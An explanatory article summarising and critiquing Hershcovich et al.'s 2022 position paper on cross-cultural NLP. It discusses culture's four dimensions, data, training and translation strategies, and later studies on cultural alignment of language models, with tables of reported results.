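# Hershcovich et al., "Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP" (2022)

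## What does the paper claim, and in what four ways does it say culture enters language technology?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems to analyse, translate or produce human language. Most of these systems now start from a pretrained language model, a neural network that first learns to predict words from a very large body of text. Developers then adapt the model to a particular job or prompt it with instructions. Adapting it usually requires annotation, in which people attach labels to examples, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review, and the model learns to reproduce them. Labels cost money, and most languages have hardly any. Cross-lingual transfer reduces the need for them. For example, a developer trains the model on labelled English examples and then runs it on Swahili, relying on what the model learned from unlabelled text in both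 languages.

In *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022) argue that language technology has to fit its users' cultures as well as their languages. On their conference slides, they write that "NLP is for people (not just languages)". The work is a position paper and a survey. They ran no experiments of their own, so the evidence is only as good as the studies they cite.

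"Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP" appeared online in March 2022 and was presented that May in Dublin, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). ChatGPT came out half a year later. The models the paper discusses are mostly ones that developers adapted to one task at a time. Twelve of the fourteen authors, including Daniel Hershcovich, list the University of Copenhagen as an affiliation. The other two are Stella Frank, then at Trento, and Katerina Margatina, at Sheffield.

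### The work it built on

The paper starts from the unequal distribution of data across languages, which Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) measured in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World*. They sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes by counting the labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the pages on Wikipedia. The bottom class, with practically no data of either kind, contained 2,191 languages (88%), with about a billion speakers. The top class contained seven languages. Speaker numbers explain little of this inequality. In their opening comparison, one language has 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, while another has 18 million speakers and about 5,500 articles.

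That is a ranking of languages, though. French is in the top class, so by this measure a French speaker in Dakar is as well served as one in Lyon.

Hovy and Yang (2021), in *The Importance of Modeling Social Factors of Language*, came closer to the problem. They complained that NLP systems handle what people say but ignore who says it, to whom and why, and they listed seven neglected factors: speaker, receiver, social relations, context, social norms, culture and ideology, and communicative goals. They thought culture and ideology, which they counted as one factor, was probably the most complicated. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* focuses on culture alone and describes four ways it enters language technology.

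A third predecessor, Bird's *Decolonising Speech and Language Technology* (2020), supplied the political argument. Bird drew on years of work with an Aboriginal community in northern Australia and admitted to having earlier put collecting data ahead of what communities wanted for themselves. Bird argued that treating Indigenous languages as data free to take alienates the speakers and may repeat the causes of language loss.

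### Culture, and why a language is a poor stand-in for it

Hershcovich and colleagues acknowledge that culture is hard to define, and describe it broadly as the way of life that distinguishes one group of people from others, including material things, beliefs and habits of speech. They also cite the anthropologist James Spradley, who defines culture as the acquired knowledge people use to interpret experience and to act. Spradley's definition is more useful for NLP. If people interpret messages through their culture, someone from another culture can misinterpret a sentence even when it is grammatical and accurate.

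Neither definition sets a size for the group. The conference slides describe culture at levels ranging from the individual through subcultures and national cultures to international ones, so "a culture" could mean that of Spain or of a few thousand people on one internet forum. Anyone using the framework has to choose the group first.

The authors then argue that languages and cultures do not correspond one to one. English spans many cultures and does not necessarily carry one set of worldviews, interests and norms. They add that one fairly homogeneous culture can span several languages, as in the Nordic countries.

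The Nordic half is poorly supported. Its only source is *It's Basically the Same Language Anyway* (2021), an opinion piece in which Sahlgren, Olsson and colleagues argue that the Nordic countries should build one large language model together. *ScandEval* (2023), a benchmark for Scandinavian language models, cites this piece on the similarity of both the languages and the culture. It also cites the linguist Jan Terje Faarlund, who thinks Danish, Norwegian and Swedish should count as a single language. If he is right, those three can't serve as an example of one culture with several languages. Finnish, which is unrelated to Danish, would have been a better example. Hershcovich et al. also weaken their own case for a homogeneous Nordic culture a few pages later, when they use Copenhagen hipsters and the Sámi as an example of two cultures that differ in how much restaurants matter. None of this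 hurts the main claim much, because the English half is enough to show that covering a language does not mean covering the people who speak it.

### Linguistic form and style

The first of the four dimensions is how people say things, as opposed to what they say. In Polish, a speaker can politely offer help with an imperative. English speakers would find that rude and would phrase the offer as a question. German speakers are often so direct that they would cause offense in English. The linguist Jenny Thomas used the term "pragmatic failure" for misunderstandings in which the listener understands the words but mistakes what the speaker meant by them. Software that had learned politeness only from English would presumably mistake the Polish offer for rudeness.

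Hershcovich et al. cite a study of English speakers with self-reported depression, which found that people of different ethnic identities expressed emotion differently, such as in their ratio of positive to negative expression. A screening tool tuned to one group could therefore miss depression in another.

Form also includes dialect, for which the paper can cite numbers. In *DziriBERT*, Abdaoui, Oussalah and colleagues (2021) collected 1.1 million tweets from Algerian cities, about 150 megabytes of text, and pretrained a model on them. They compared it with multilingual models and general Arabic models on two collections of Algerian text. One is mostly tweets in Arabic script. The other has 1,279 sentences in Roman letters, which many Algerians use online, with digits for sounds the Roman alphabet lacks.

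| Model | What it is | Sentiment accuracy, mostly Arabic script | Sentiment accuracy, Roman script |
|---|---|---|---|
| DziriBERT | Algerian dialect, 150 MB of tweets | 80.5% | 63.5% |
| MARBERT | Arabic, 128 GB, pretrained on tweets | 80.6% | 58.0% |
| AraBERT | Standard Arabic | 73.8% | 49.1% |
| mBERT | Multilingual | 74.2% | 52.6% |

Hershcovich and colleagues report that the Algerian model did better at sentiment classification than a multilingual or a general Arabic model, which is true for mBERT and AraBERT. It did better than MARBERT only on the Roman-script sentences, though matching a model trained on nearly a thousand times as much text is still impressive. But the clearest gain came from a spelling system that was probably rare in the other models' training text, so it is weak evidence for a claim about culture. Ordinary work on languages and dialects already came closer to covering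 form than any of the other three dimensions.

### Common ground

Common ground is what members of a culture can assume they all know. The authors divide it into concepts and common sense.

People divide the world into concepts differently. The Danish word *kop* can mean a cup or a mug, so a translator into English has to choose between them. The word alone doesn't settle which is right, though a picture would. Categories for colours and family relations also vary, as does the boundary between hand and arm. Much work on multilingual NLP assumes that all languages share roughly the same underlying structure of meanings, and the authors think this assumption fails wherever concepts don't match.

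The paper's main evidence is a dataset called MaRVL, which Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues introduced in *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures* (2021). Emanuele Bugliarello also co-wrote the position paper. Much of computer vision relies on ImageNet, a picture collection whose list of concepts comes from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. For MaRVL, the researchers instead hired five native speakers each of Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese, gave them 18 broad fields such as musical instruments, and asked for things that were common or representative where they lived. They kept the five concepts with the most votes in each field, or more if there were ties, as long as each had at least two votes, which produced 454 concepts. Other native speakers found photographs of these concepts, and professional translators wrote sentences that were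 true of some pairs of photographs and false of others. A model has to determine whether a sentence is true of a given pair.

Hershcovich and colleagues write that about a quarter of these concepts had no English match in WordNet, but Liu and colleagues give the figure as 21.1%, ranging from 8.0% for Swahili to 30.2% for Tamil. The speakers were choosing things typical of their culture, so the figure doesn't mean that a fifth of all Turkish concepts are missing from English. A concept can also be missing from WordNet even though many English speakers have a word for it, as with dosa.

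A different result from the same study seems to me-free judgement the stronger support.

[Correction: the sentence above is garbled and should read "A different result from the same study is stronger support."]

Two multilingual models that had learned the task in English scored about 73% on an English test of the same kind. On MaRVL they averaged 54% and 56%, where guessing gets 50% and people get 96%. Liu and colleagues used the Chinese portion to find out why. They translated its sentences into English by hand, keeping the Chinese concepts and photographs, and accuracy was still about 10 points below the English test. They also translated 250 descriptions from the English test into Chinese, keeping the original photographs, and the two models lost 16 points. Unfamiliar language and unfamiliar content therefore each lowered accuracy on their own. The experiment covers only one language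 and two models that are small by today's standards, and the 10-point gap combines the effects of new concepts and new styles of photograph, but it comes close to testing the paper's central claim directly.

Common sense is the other part of common ground. Some of it is nearly universal because everyone has a body and lives with gravity, such as the knowledge that a glass of juice dropped on a hard floor makes a mess. Other common sense, such as how a wedding should go and why, differs from place to place.

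### Aboutness

Aboutness concerns the topics people care to discuss. It differs from common ground because people may know what beer is and have nothing to say about it. They care about some topics out of necessity, as farmers do about weather, and about others because of fashion.

The paper's best example is beer reviews, which researchers routinely use to test sentiment analysis, the task of telling favourable text from unfavourable. "Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP" cites three such studies from 2019 and 2020. In a culture that drinks no beer, a good score on this test is little evidence that the method is useful. Another standard collection covers cameras, laptops, restaurants and films, all from American websites. Food datasets have the same slant. One earlier dataset dealt entirely with pizza, whereas MaRVL includes the *vada*, an Indian snack.

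Even when news reports from different parts of the world cover the same event, they stress different goals and motives. This matters for anyone building a system to write news in many languages.

Hershcovich and colleagues give examples here but no measurements. Their conference slides add a study that mapped the people and places in datasets across many languages and found that the United States and Europe were over-represented.

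### Objectives and values

The last dimension covers two rather different things: what people hold to be good, and what researchers want from language technology.

The authors begin with NLP researchers themselves, who prize novelty, unlike more tradition-minded cultures. Hershcovich (2022), in a workshop talk also titled *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, listed accuracy, fairness, robustness and interpretability as common aims of "NLP research culture". The field is therefore a culture too, and its preferences shape its tasks. Research on automatic summarisation assumes that a summary should be short, and research on machine translation aims for fluent output, though users may care more about being able to understand it. These are fair questions to raise, although the authors name no culture whose readers want long summaries. Bird's argument also applies here, since expanding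 technology to every language is the researchers' goal and a community may have other plans for its own language.

Values in the everyday sense are easier to illustrate. Beer reviews in an application may be offensive as well as irrelevant where religion forbids alcohol. The slides also give an example in which GPT-3 summarised a German passage that expressed sympathy for refugees and called for principles drawn from the constitution. Three times, it produced a summary in which the speaker favoured limiting immigration. The authors interpret this as American values replacing German ones, but it might equally be poor summarisation, and one case is not enough to tell.

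Respecting a culture's values can also conflict with protecting the people those values harm, a problem the authors raise and leave open.

### One classifier, four failures

This example is not from the paper. A company trains a classifier on American restaurant reviews labeled for sentiment and for topics such as food, service and price. It uses cross-lingual transfer to run the classifier on Indonesian reviews, and an app ranks restaurants by the results.

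The classifier can fail because of differences in form. For example, a diner who disliked the meal writes that it was *kurang cocok di lidah*, literally "less suited to the tongue". Indonesian readers recognise this as a complaint, but the classifier scores it as neutral because it was trained on reviews by Americans, who write "awful" and "never again".

Another diner mentions that the waiters brought fifteen dishes nobody had ordered. In many Padang restaurants, the staff normally cover the table with plates and guests pay for what they eat. The classifier scores the review as negative, and a perfect translation would not help, because the problem is a lack of common ground.

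Several reviewers note that the restaurant has a prayer room. The American data had no label for prayer rooms, so the app leaves out information that some readers were looking for. The app fails on aboutness even if every sentiment score is correct.

Finally, a reviewer raves about the roast pork and the cocktails. The classifier correctly scores the review as positive, and the app moves the restaurant up the list for everyone, including observant Muslims who would want to avoid it. The fault lies in the company's objective of ranking restaurants by how much earlier diners enjoyed them, so more data of the same kind would not fix it.

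The prayer room could just as well go under values, since people mention it because of religion. Hershcovich and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions overlap in this way and may be difficult to separate. A language's vocabulary reflects both the concepts its speakers have and the things they care to discuss, and levels of formality in Japanese are a matter of style that follows from social hierarchy. Their beer review example appears under two headings. They also "do not pretend to cover all relevant aspects of culture", and refer readers to sociologists' frameworks. Other NLP researchers have since proposed rival schemes.

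## What did the paper tell researchers to do, and how well has that advice held up?

Hershcovich and colleagues group their strategies by where a researcher could intervene, which is in collecting data, training a model, or translating between cultures, rather than offering one remedy for each of their four dimensions. Their conference slides label these groups data, models and tasks. Evaluation comes up under all three instead of having its own heading, because researchers need a way to measure cultural failure to tell whether a remedy worked.

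### Data collection

Hershcovich and colleagues first advise developers to choose data sources that suit the culture of the eventual users, and to document their choices. C4, for example, a large collection of English web pages that developers use for pretraining, is skewed towards US government sites and mainstream American media. Its makers tried to filter out slurs and obscenities, but the filter also removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities, including African Americans and LGBTQ people.

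Hershcovich and colleagues also want a more varied pool of annotators, and they want dataset makers to publish every annotator's label. Suppose five people judge whether a comment is hateful, and only the two from India recognise a caste insult. A majority vote would record the comment as harmless and discard their labels. They cite several studies to support the view that models generalise better when they train on the disagreements too.

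Many languages have no labelled data, so researchers often create some by annotation projection. They take a labelled English sentence and its translation, match their words with software, and copy the labels across. A looser version skips the matching. For example, XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contains English sentence pairs and their translations into other languages, which keep the English labels.

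Translating an English dataset doesn't remove its cultural assumptions. One item in an English commonsense dataset compares the heat of sauces made with jalapeños and habaneros. Another relies on the inference that Finley, who has four children, is more likely to go trick-or-treating than Colt, who has none. Even in flawless Tamil, the second item would still test knowledge of Halloween, so a model trained on American text would pass it where one with excellent Tamil common sense could fail.

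Automatic filtering is a weak way to remove culture-specific content from translated datasets. One team machine-translated two commonsense datasets into 14 languages and dropped items that contained "social" keywords or seemed emotionally loaded. Hershcovich and colleagues point out that such a filter misses references to things like jalapeños and sports teams. They prefer another team's approach, which let translators paraphrase, substitute a similar local concept, or borrow the foreign word.

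Collecting native training data for every culture would be far too expensive. As a compromise, the paper recommends training on whatever data exists but having native speakers write the test data, or at least translate it carefully. MaRVL, the picture dataset described above, follows this plan. The reasoning seems right about measurement, because if the training and test data both come from English, they share the same assumptions and a good score can't reveal them.

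Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide a good check on this in *DaKultur*. They asked Danish speakers to write prompts that require knowledge of Denmark, such as what to do with a 25-year-old who is still single (the tradition is to cover them in cinnamon). The participants saw answers from three models in shuffled order and accepted or rejected each one. Five other Danish speakers then checked that the prompts depended on Danish culture, which left 1,038 rated answers from 63 participants.

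All three models were versions of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and all were trained to follow instructions using examples machine-translated into Danish. Only SnakModel was first given additional pretraining on ordinary Danish text.

| Model | Danish proverbs | Danish citizenship tests | Questions translated from English | Answers people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
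| Llama 2 base, translated instructions | 49.1 | 58.5 | 64.4 | 13.9% |
| Llama 2 chat, translated instructions | 57.3 | 55.6 | 62.5 | 15.0% |
| SnakModel, Danish text plus translated instructions | 71.1 | 71.9 | 64.7 | 42.4% |

The models scored almost the same on the translated questions, although people accepted SnakModel's answers about three times as often. Even the unadapted Llama 2, which replies in English by default, scored 63.5 on them. SnakModel scored much higher than the other models on the proverbs and citizenship tests, which were originally written in Danish. These results strongly support using test data written in the target language instead of translated data.

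The acceptance rates also suggest that the compromise was too modest about training. Participants rejected answers because the content was wrong or incomplete, and almost never because the Danish was bad, so the models had learned the language from the translated instructions without learning much of the culture. Training on plain Danish text, which needs no annotators, raised acceptance from 14% to 42%. That option is available for Danish, but not for the roughly 2,200 languages that Joshi and colleagues found to have practically no data.

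Müller-Eberstein and colleagues recruited mainly through universities, and their participants avoided politics and moral disputes, so we can learn little about values from the study. The models were small and dated even then, so the 42% figure is not a good estimate of current models' knowledge of Denmark. Comparing the first and third models still isolates the effect of the Danish pretraining, since they differ in nothing else.

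Researchers have readily followed the evaluation half of the advice. Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026), in *CULTUREMINE*, surveyed over 375 papers on culture in NLP, of which 320 contributed datasets. For cultural knowledge, they counted more than 100 datasets and fewer than 20 systems meant to improve it, and they recommend prioritizing improvement over more datasets. Researchers also still commonly use machine translation to extend datasets to new languages, along with text that language models generate and people check.

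### Model training

Most languages would hardly appear in training if developers used web text in its natural proportions. The usual fix is to draw on small languages more often than their share of the text warrants. If language $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the text, training samples it with probability

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 nothing changes, and at 0 every language gets an equal share. Take three languages with 90%, 9% and 1% of the text, and set $\alpha$ to 0.3. The powers come to 0.969, 0.486 and 0.251, and dividing each by their sum gives about 57%, 28% and 15%. The smallest language now turns up about fifteen times as often, though only because the model sees the same text repeatedly. According to the studies that Hershcovich and colleagues cite, more even sampling helps languages with little data and hurts those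 with a lot.

"Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP" calls such methods "culture-agnostic" because they balance languages without regard to the cultures within them. If the biggest language in the example above is English, and 95% of the English text is American, it is still 95% American after resampling. Text by people who write other kinds of English, in Lagos or Delhi for example, falls from 4.5% of the total to 2.8%.

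"Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP" suggests applying the same principle to cultures. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, American and other English would then split roughly 71 to 29. But somebody would first have to decide how small the cultural groups should be and label the text accordingly. Treating every person as a separate group raises privacy problems, while a group as large as "Spanish speakers" hides most of the differences that matter. The slides call this tension a "generalisation-representation trade-off".

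Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) leaves the data alone and changes the goal of training. A model's loss is a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Ordinary training makes the average loss as small as possible. Group DRO instead looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the largest group loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g$ is the loss on group $g$. Keep the shares of 90%, 9% and 1%, and imagine one model with losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 on the three groups and another with 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The first has the better average, 0.206 against 0.301. Group DRO prefers the second, because its worst loss is 0.4 instead of 0.8. Whether that is an improvement is partly a question of values: 99% of the data gets somewhat worse predictions so that 1% can get much better ones.

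There is some evidence that methods of this kind even out performance across languages. Hershcovich and colleagues cite one study on analysing grammar in which a related technique did so, as well as a failure that four of them had helped to document.

Lent, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021), in *On Language Models for Creoles*, had good reason to expect group DRO to work, because Creole languages vary a lot between speakers. In Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, a speaker of Chinese and a speaker of Malay may use quite different words to call a man lecherous. A model trained to do well even on its worst-performing group should cope better with that variety.

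Lent and colleagues continued training two versions of BERT, an older language model, on Singlish, Nigerian Pidgin and Haitian Creole. In some runs they mixed in languages that had influenced the creoles, such as Yoruba and French. For group DRO, they defined the groups by language, with one big group and random groups as controls. Ordinary training did better than group DRO, including with smaller models and stronger safeguards against overfitting. They concluded that creoles are probably stable enough for ordinary training. *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs* (2022) reports that the best models came from straightforward training on the creole, without data from its relatives.

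Hershcovich and colleagues describe this as "no benefit", which is more favorable to group DRO than the original finding. But the groups were languages, or combinations of languages detected in a sentence, and for Haitian Creole only 8,192 training sentences were in the creole itself. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how group DRO would perform if the groups were cultures. It does mean that the suggestion to use group DRO for cultures was based on hope rather than evidence when they made it.

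The paper's strategies don't include prompting, unsurprisingly for early 2022, but it has since become an obvious thing to try. In *Does Mapo Tofu Contain Coffee?*, Zhou, Karidi and colleagues (2024) used food to test whether prompting in a culture's own language, such as Chinese for China, draws out a model's knowledge of that culture. Hershcovich co-wrote the study, which appeared at a conference in 2025. The team built FmLAMA, a dataset of 33,600 dish entries from Wikidata, a public database. Models had to complete sentences that name a dish's ingredients, in English, Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian or Hebrew.

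The guess was wrong, since Llama 3, the best of the models, did better with English prompts for every cuisine, including Chinese. English prompts with the dish's name in another language scored lower than prompts entirely in English, but higher than prompts entirely in the other language. Naming the country the dish comes from helped across models. So the language of a prompt and the culture it concerns are separate choices, much as the position paper's main argument would suggest.

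People familiar with each cuisine also rated the ingredients Llama 3 gave, accepting 72% for British dishes, 70% for American, 69% for Chinese and 45% for Russian. Zhou and colleagues see a bias towards the United States and other places where English has official status. The Chinese figure fits that poorly, and small gaps mean little because each country's dishes had a different set of three judges. The errors are more informative, because they show that the model had enough information to place a dish in a country but then fell back on a stereotype. Pasta made up 47% of the wrong ingredients it gave for Italian dishes, and butter made up 45% of those for French dishes.

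Hershcovich et al. insist that nothing can replace more data from minority cultures. DaKultur's direct comparison supports the view that more native text helps. Another result seems to point the other way, because the number of dishes a country had in the dataset correlated at 0.60 with the scores of BERT's smaller version, but at only 0.13 with Llama 3's. This is much weaker evidence, though, because dish entries in Wikidata are a poor measure of how much a model has read about a country's food.

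Later researchers have mostly taken different approaches from those the paper proposed. Chakraborty and colleagues counted over 70 papers with new systems that rely on prompting. The most common training method by far was supervised fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired answers, often drawn from value surveys. Group DRO is not among the trends they describe. They also found that 82% of the papers that tried to improve a system worked on a single cultural capability, such as knowledge or safety. Their collection came mainly from one archive of NLP papers, so it may miss much of what AI companies do when they train their own models.

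### Translation

Hershcovich and colleagues argue that preserving meaning, a translator's usual aim, can be the wrong aim when translating across cultures. They borrow an example from earlier work on adapting names: "I saw Merkel eating a Berliner from Dietsch on the ICE". Every word has an English equivalent or needs none, but a reader in Ohio may still not understand what happened.

Translators can adapt unfamiliar entities by replacing each with its nearest local counterpart. In an example from Hershcovich and colleagues' slides, Biden eats a Boston Cream from Dunkin' Donuts on the Acela. Translators can also explain the entities, so that Merkel, the former German chancellor, eats a jam doughnut on a high-speed train. The adapted sentence is easy to read but false, which might be fine in a comic novel but not in a newspaper. The explained version is true, though rather laboured. The choice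 depends on the translation's purpose, and the paper gives no rule for making it. In 2024, *Cultural Adaptation of Menus* still described cultural adaptation as well explored in translation studies but understudied in NLP.

Hershcovich and several other colleagues later tested adaptation with recipes, which have a clearer purpose than most texts. The cook has to be able to make the dish, and it should still be recognisable. They compared how models and people rewrote Chinese recipes for English-speaking cooks and English recipes for Chinese cooks. Raters scored the results from 1 to 7.

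GPT-4 averaged 6.0 for cultural appropriateness when adapting recipes from Chinese into English, and the human writers averaged 4.6. From English into Chinese the two were level, at 4.4 and 4.3, and the humans did slightly better at preserving the dish and at grammar. The Chinese-to-English result overstates GPT-4's advantage because the human writers were all native Chinese speakers working in a second language. It also rests on only 25 recipes, with one rater for each.

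Given a Chinese recipe for red bean soup, GPT-4 kept the rice wine, suggested dry sherry as a substitute, and added the quantities that the original had left to the cook's judgement. This is closer to explaining the recipe than to replacing its ingredients. A translation model trained on pairs of similar recipes replaced nearly everything and produced a kidney bean soup with olive oil, oregano, tomatoes and beef broth, which would suit an American kitchen but is a different dish. For preserving the original dish, GPT-4 averaged 5.9 and the translation model 3.0.

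Wine reviews make the choice harder because they consist largely of comparisons with other things. "Raspberry" means little to many Chinese readers, who rarely eat raspberries, and the literal Chinese for "earthy" can suggest dirt. In *Do LLMs Understand Wine Descriptors Across Cultures?* (2025), another study Hershcovich co-wrote, Zou, Wen and colleagues had five bilingual raters, including a Master of Wine, score translations from 1 to 7. Their criteria included cultural proximity, meaning how much a translation uses terms familiar to its new readers.

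From English into Chinese, ChatGPT scored higher than the human translations on overall quality (5.9 to 5.0) but lower on cultural proximity (4.5 to 5.8). The Master of Wine thought that both ChatGPT's versions and the human ones were correct but boring, and perhaps too literal. Zou and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with different prompts.

| Prompt given to ChatGPT | Faithful to the information | Cultural proximity | Overall quality |
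|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 6.38 | 4.38 | 5.69 |
| Cultural prompt | 6.24 | 4.50 | 5.94 |
| Detailed cultural prompt | 5.75 | 4.88 | 5.56 |
| Self-explanation | 4.94 | 5.75 | 5.50 |

The more familiar a review became, the less faithfully it conveyed the original, which is a measured example of the Berliner problem. This trade-off may not always hold, however. Qwen2.5, a much smaller model with more Chinese in its training data, beat the human translations on overall quality (5.6), cultural proximity (6.0) and faithfulness. That would fit the lesson from Danish about native text, but GLM4, which also had more Chinese training data, fell short of the human translations on overall quality and proximity. Two models are too few to tell whether the additional Chinese training data made the difference.

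The paper's advice on evaluating translations has held up best. Hershcovich and colleagues warned against scoring a cultural translation by its similarity to a reference, since there are many good ways to adapt a text, and they called for human judges who know the culture. Zou and colleagues later tested BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference. For translations into Chinese, its correlation with human ratings was 0.41 for faithfulness and only 0.14 for cultural proximity. Using a language model as the judge did not solve the problem, as GPT-4o rated the overall quality of the Chinese translations at 5.7 on average, while people rated it at 4.1. Chakraborty and colleagues found in 2026 that work on cultural translation still often relies on BLEU and similar measures.

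## Whose values should a language model serve, and what has the study of cultural alignment found?

Hershcovich and colleagues want language technology to respect each culture's values and also to protect the people those values harm, which they admit leaves the field in an "impossible position". Suppose a foreign company offers a chatbot in a country where most people think a wife should obey her husband, and a woman asks it whether she may open a bank account without telling her husband. The chatbot would fail to protect her if it answered as the majority would, but if it encouraged her, the company would be overruling the country's view of marriage.

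One reason to defer to a culture's own values is that outsiders have a bad record of imposing theirs. Hershcovich and colleagues think computing has inherited colonial habits, and that using software to push one culture's values onto another would continue them. The imposed values wouldn't be neutral either. For example, the makers of Delphi, a model built to make moral judgements, say it reflects the English-speaking cultures of the United States.

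On the other hand, a model learns sexism from sexist text whether or not anybody wants it to. Leaving that bias in place is also a choice, and it harms vulnerable people. Hershcovich and colleagues acknowledge that removing such biases means changing cultures, they hope into fairer ones. They argue that marginalised people deserve technology that serves them, just as other members of a culture do. That seems right, and it means that much of the conflict is between members of the same culture, such as the woman with the bank account and her husband.

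Hershcovich et al. (2022) advise researchers to work with members of a culture, who can best judge which parts of it researchers may appropriately challenge. They also look to UNESCO for international rules. They don't decide which values should prevail, writing that "It is not our place to settle this conflict", but they insist that researchers ask that question in every case.

### Who speaks for a culture?

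Working with members of a culture makes up for what outsiders don't know. It doesn't help when the members disagree, because whoever picks the collaborators then decides much of the outcome.

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, measured how much agreement there is for a model to represent. They used cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology for questions that have no answer key. The researcher correlates each respondent's answers with everyone else's, extracts the main pattern of agreement, and scores each person's "competence" by how closely they follow it. The consensus answer is an average weighted by competence. This is sensible for finding out which herbs a village uses against fever, but it is a poor guide to the rights of wives, since the people with the lowest competence scores may be the ones who need protecting.

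The method is still useful for checking whether models exaggerate agreement. Pothugunta and Lalor gave ten models six prompts each and compared the answers with an international opinion poll in ten countries. On religion, the models matched at least 80% of the human consensus answers on average, but agreed with one another more than people did. On science and technology, they matched fewer than half of the consensus answers and still agreed with one another more than people did. On happiness, they agreed with one another less than people did. Sixty sets of answers from ten models are not a sample of a population, so the size of these gaps means little. But anyone who consulted several models to learn whether people in a country agreed about religion would overestimate their agreement.

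Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, tried to take dissent into account. For each country, they used survey data to write four prompts describing a young person, a middle-aged person, an older person and the country as a whole. They averaged the model's preferences under the four prompts, then searched nearby for an answer that none of the four personas would strongly reject. They tested this on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Across 20 countries, the distance from people's measured preferences fell by 10% to 24% for six of seven models. Most of the gain came from averaging across the four prompts and from a running average for each country; the search added less. The prompts also divide people only by age, so they would not represent the woman in the example as a woman.

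### How researchers compare a model with a country

Cultural alignment is the degree to which a model's answers or behaviour match the values, norms or expectations of a given culture. The body of the 2022 position paper doesn't use the phrase, but a follow-up study does. *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) cited the position paper for its definition of culture and its four dimensions, and set out to measure ChatGPT's cultural alignment. Hershcovich was the last author, and Laura Cabello, another of the position paper's fourteen authors, also took part. The study covered only the values half of the position paper's "objectives and values" dimension. Surveys ask people about work, religion and politics, but seldom about what they want from language technology.

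Cao and colleagues used a survey by Geert Hofstede, whom the position paper had mentioned only in its conclusion. It has 24 questions, mostly about work, which produce six scores: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Each score combines the average answers to four questions. Individualism, for example, is

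$$\text{IDV} = 35(m_{04} - m_{01}) + 35(m_{09} - m_{06}) + C$$

where the $m$ values are average answers about job security (04), time for personal life (01), a job that family and friends respect (09) and interesting work (06). People answer from 1, "of utmost importance", to 5, "of very little or no importance". If the averages are 2.0, 1.5, 2.6 and 2.0 in that order, the score is 17.5 + 21 = 38.5, plus $C$. The researcher chooses the constant $C$ to put the scores on a convenient scale, so differences between populations mean more than the score of any one.

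The World Values Survey covers far more topics, including family, religion, ethics and corruption. Its 2017–2022 round reached over 80,000 people in 66 countries. When pollsters asked people in Andorra how interested they were in politics, 15% said very, 29% somewhat, 28% not very and 28% not at all. A researcher can ask a model the same question and check whether it picks "somewhat", the most common answer. That would ignore the 71% who answered differently, so newer studies often compare the whole spread of answers.

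Both surveys have weaknesses as benchmarks. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, point out that models have probably read the World Values Survey's questions and published results. They also cite a warning that the survey's value scales aren't comparable between countries outside the advanced post-industrial democracies.

### Default values and requested ones

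The 2023 ChatGPT study by Cao and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest. They asked ChatGPT Hofstede's survey questions about an average person from each of five countries, such as "an average American" or "an average Chinese". They used two English wordings and each country's own language, then correlated ChatGPT's scores on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions with each country's real scores.

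| Country | English, "an average…" | English, "in the … culture setting" | Country's own language |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.70 | 0.41 | – |
| China | −0.77 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Germany | −0.66 | −0.14 | 0.20 |
| Japan | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Spain | 0.26 | −0.06 | 0.32 |

They concluded that ChatGPT fitted American culture best and that English prompts reduced the differences between cultures in its answers. The table only weakly supports this, because each correlation is based on six pairs of numbers and none is statistically significant (the correlation for American culture is 0.70, p = 0.12). Rewording the English prompt alone changed the correlation for China from −0.77 to 0.32.

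Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, used a more careful design to test whether models that are better at a language also fit its speakers' values better. They asked models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic. The prompts never named a country, so the only clue was their language (English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese). They then correlated the share of imagined people in favour of each topic with the real share. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma and three generations of OpenAI's models up to GPT-4o.

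Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills also had a better cultural fit in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this held only in English. The relationship was not significant in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the more capable models had a worse fit. Five of the six models were closer to American values than to Dutch ones when prompted in Dutch, but none showed an American bias in Portuguese. These results suggest that a model can be proficient in a language without matching its speakers' values, although six models and four European languages are a small sample.

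The low level of fit is more striking than the differences. The best correlations were around 0.4, whereas the countries in the study mostly correlate with one another at 0.7 to 0.95. Another country's answers would usually be a better guide to what Danes think than the answers one of these models gives in Danish. Much of the problem was noise, as models gave different answers when the same topic came up again. Rystrøm and colleagues found that self-consistency predicted cultural fit better than language skill did. This is partly a statistical effect, because answers that vary at random can't correlate well with anything.

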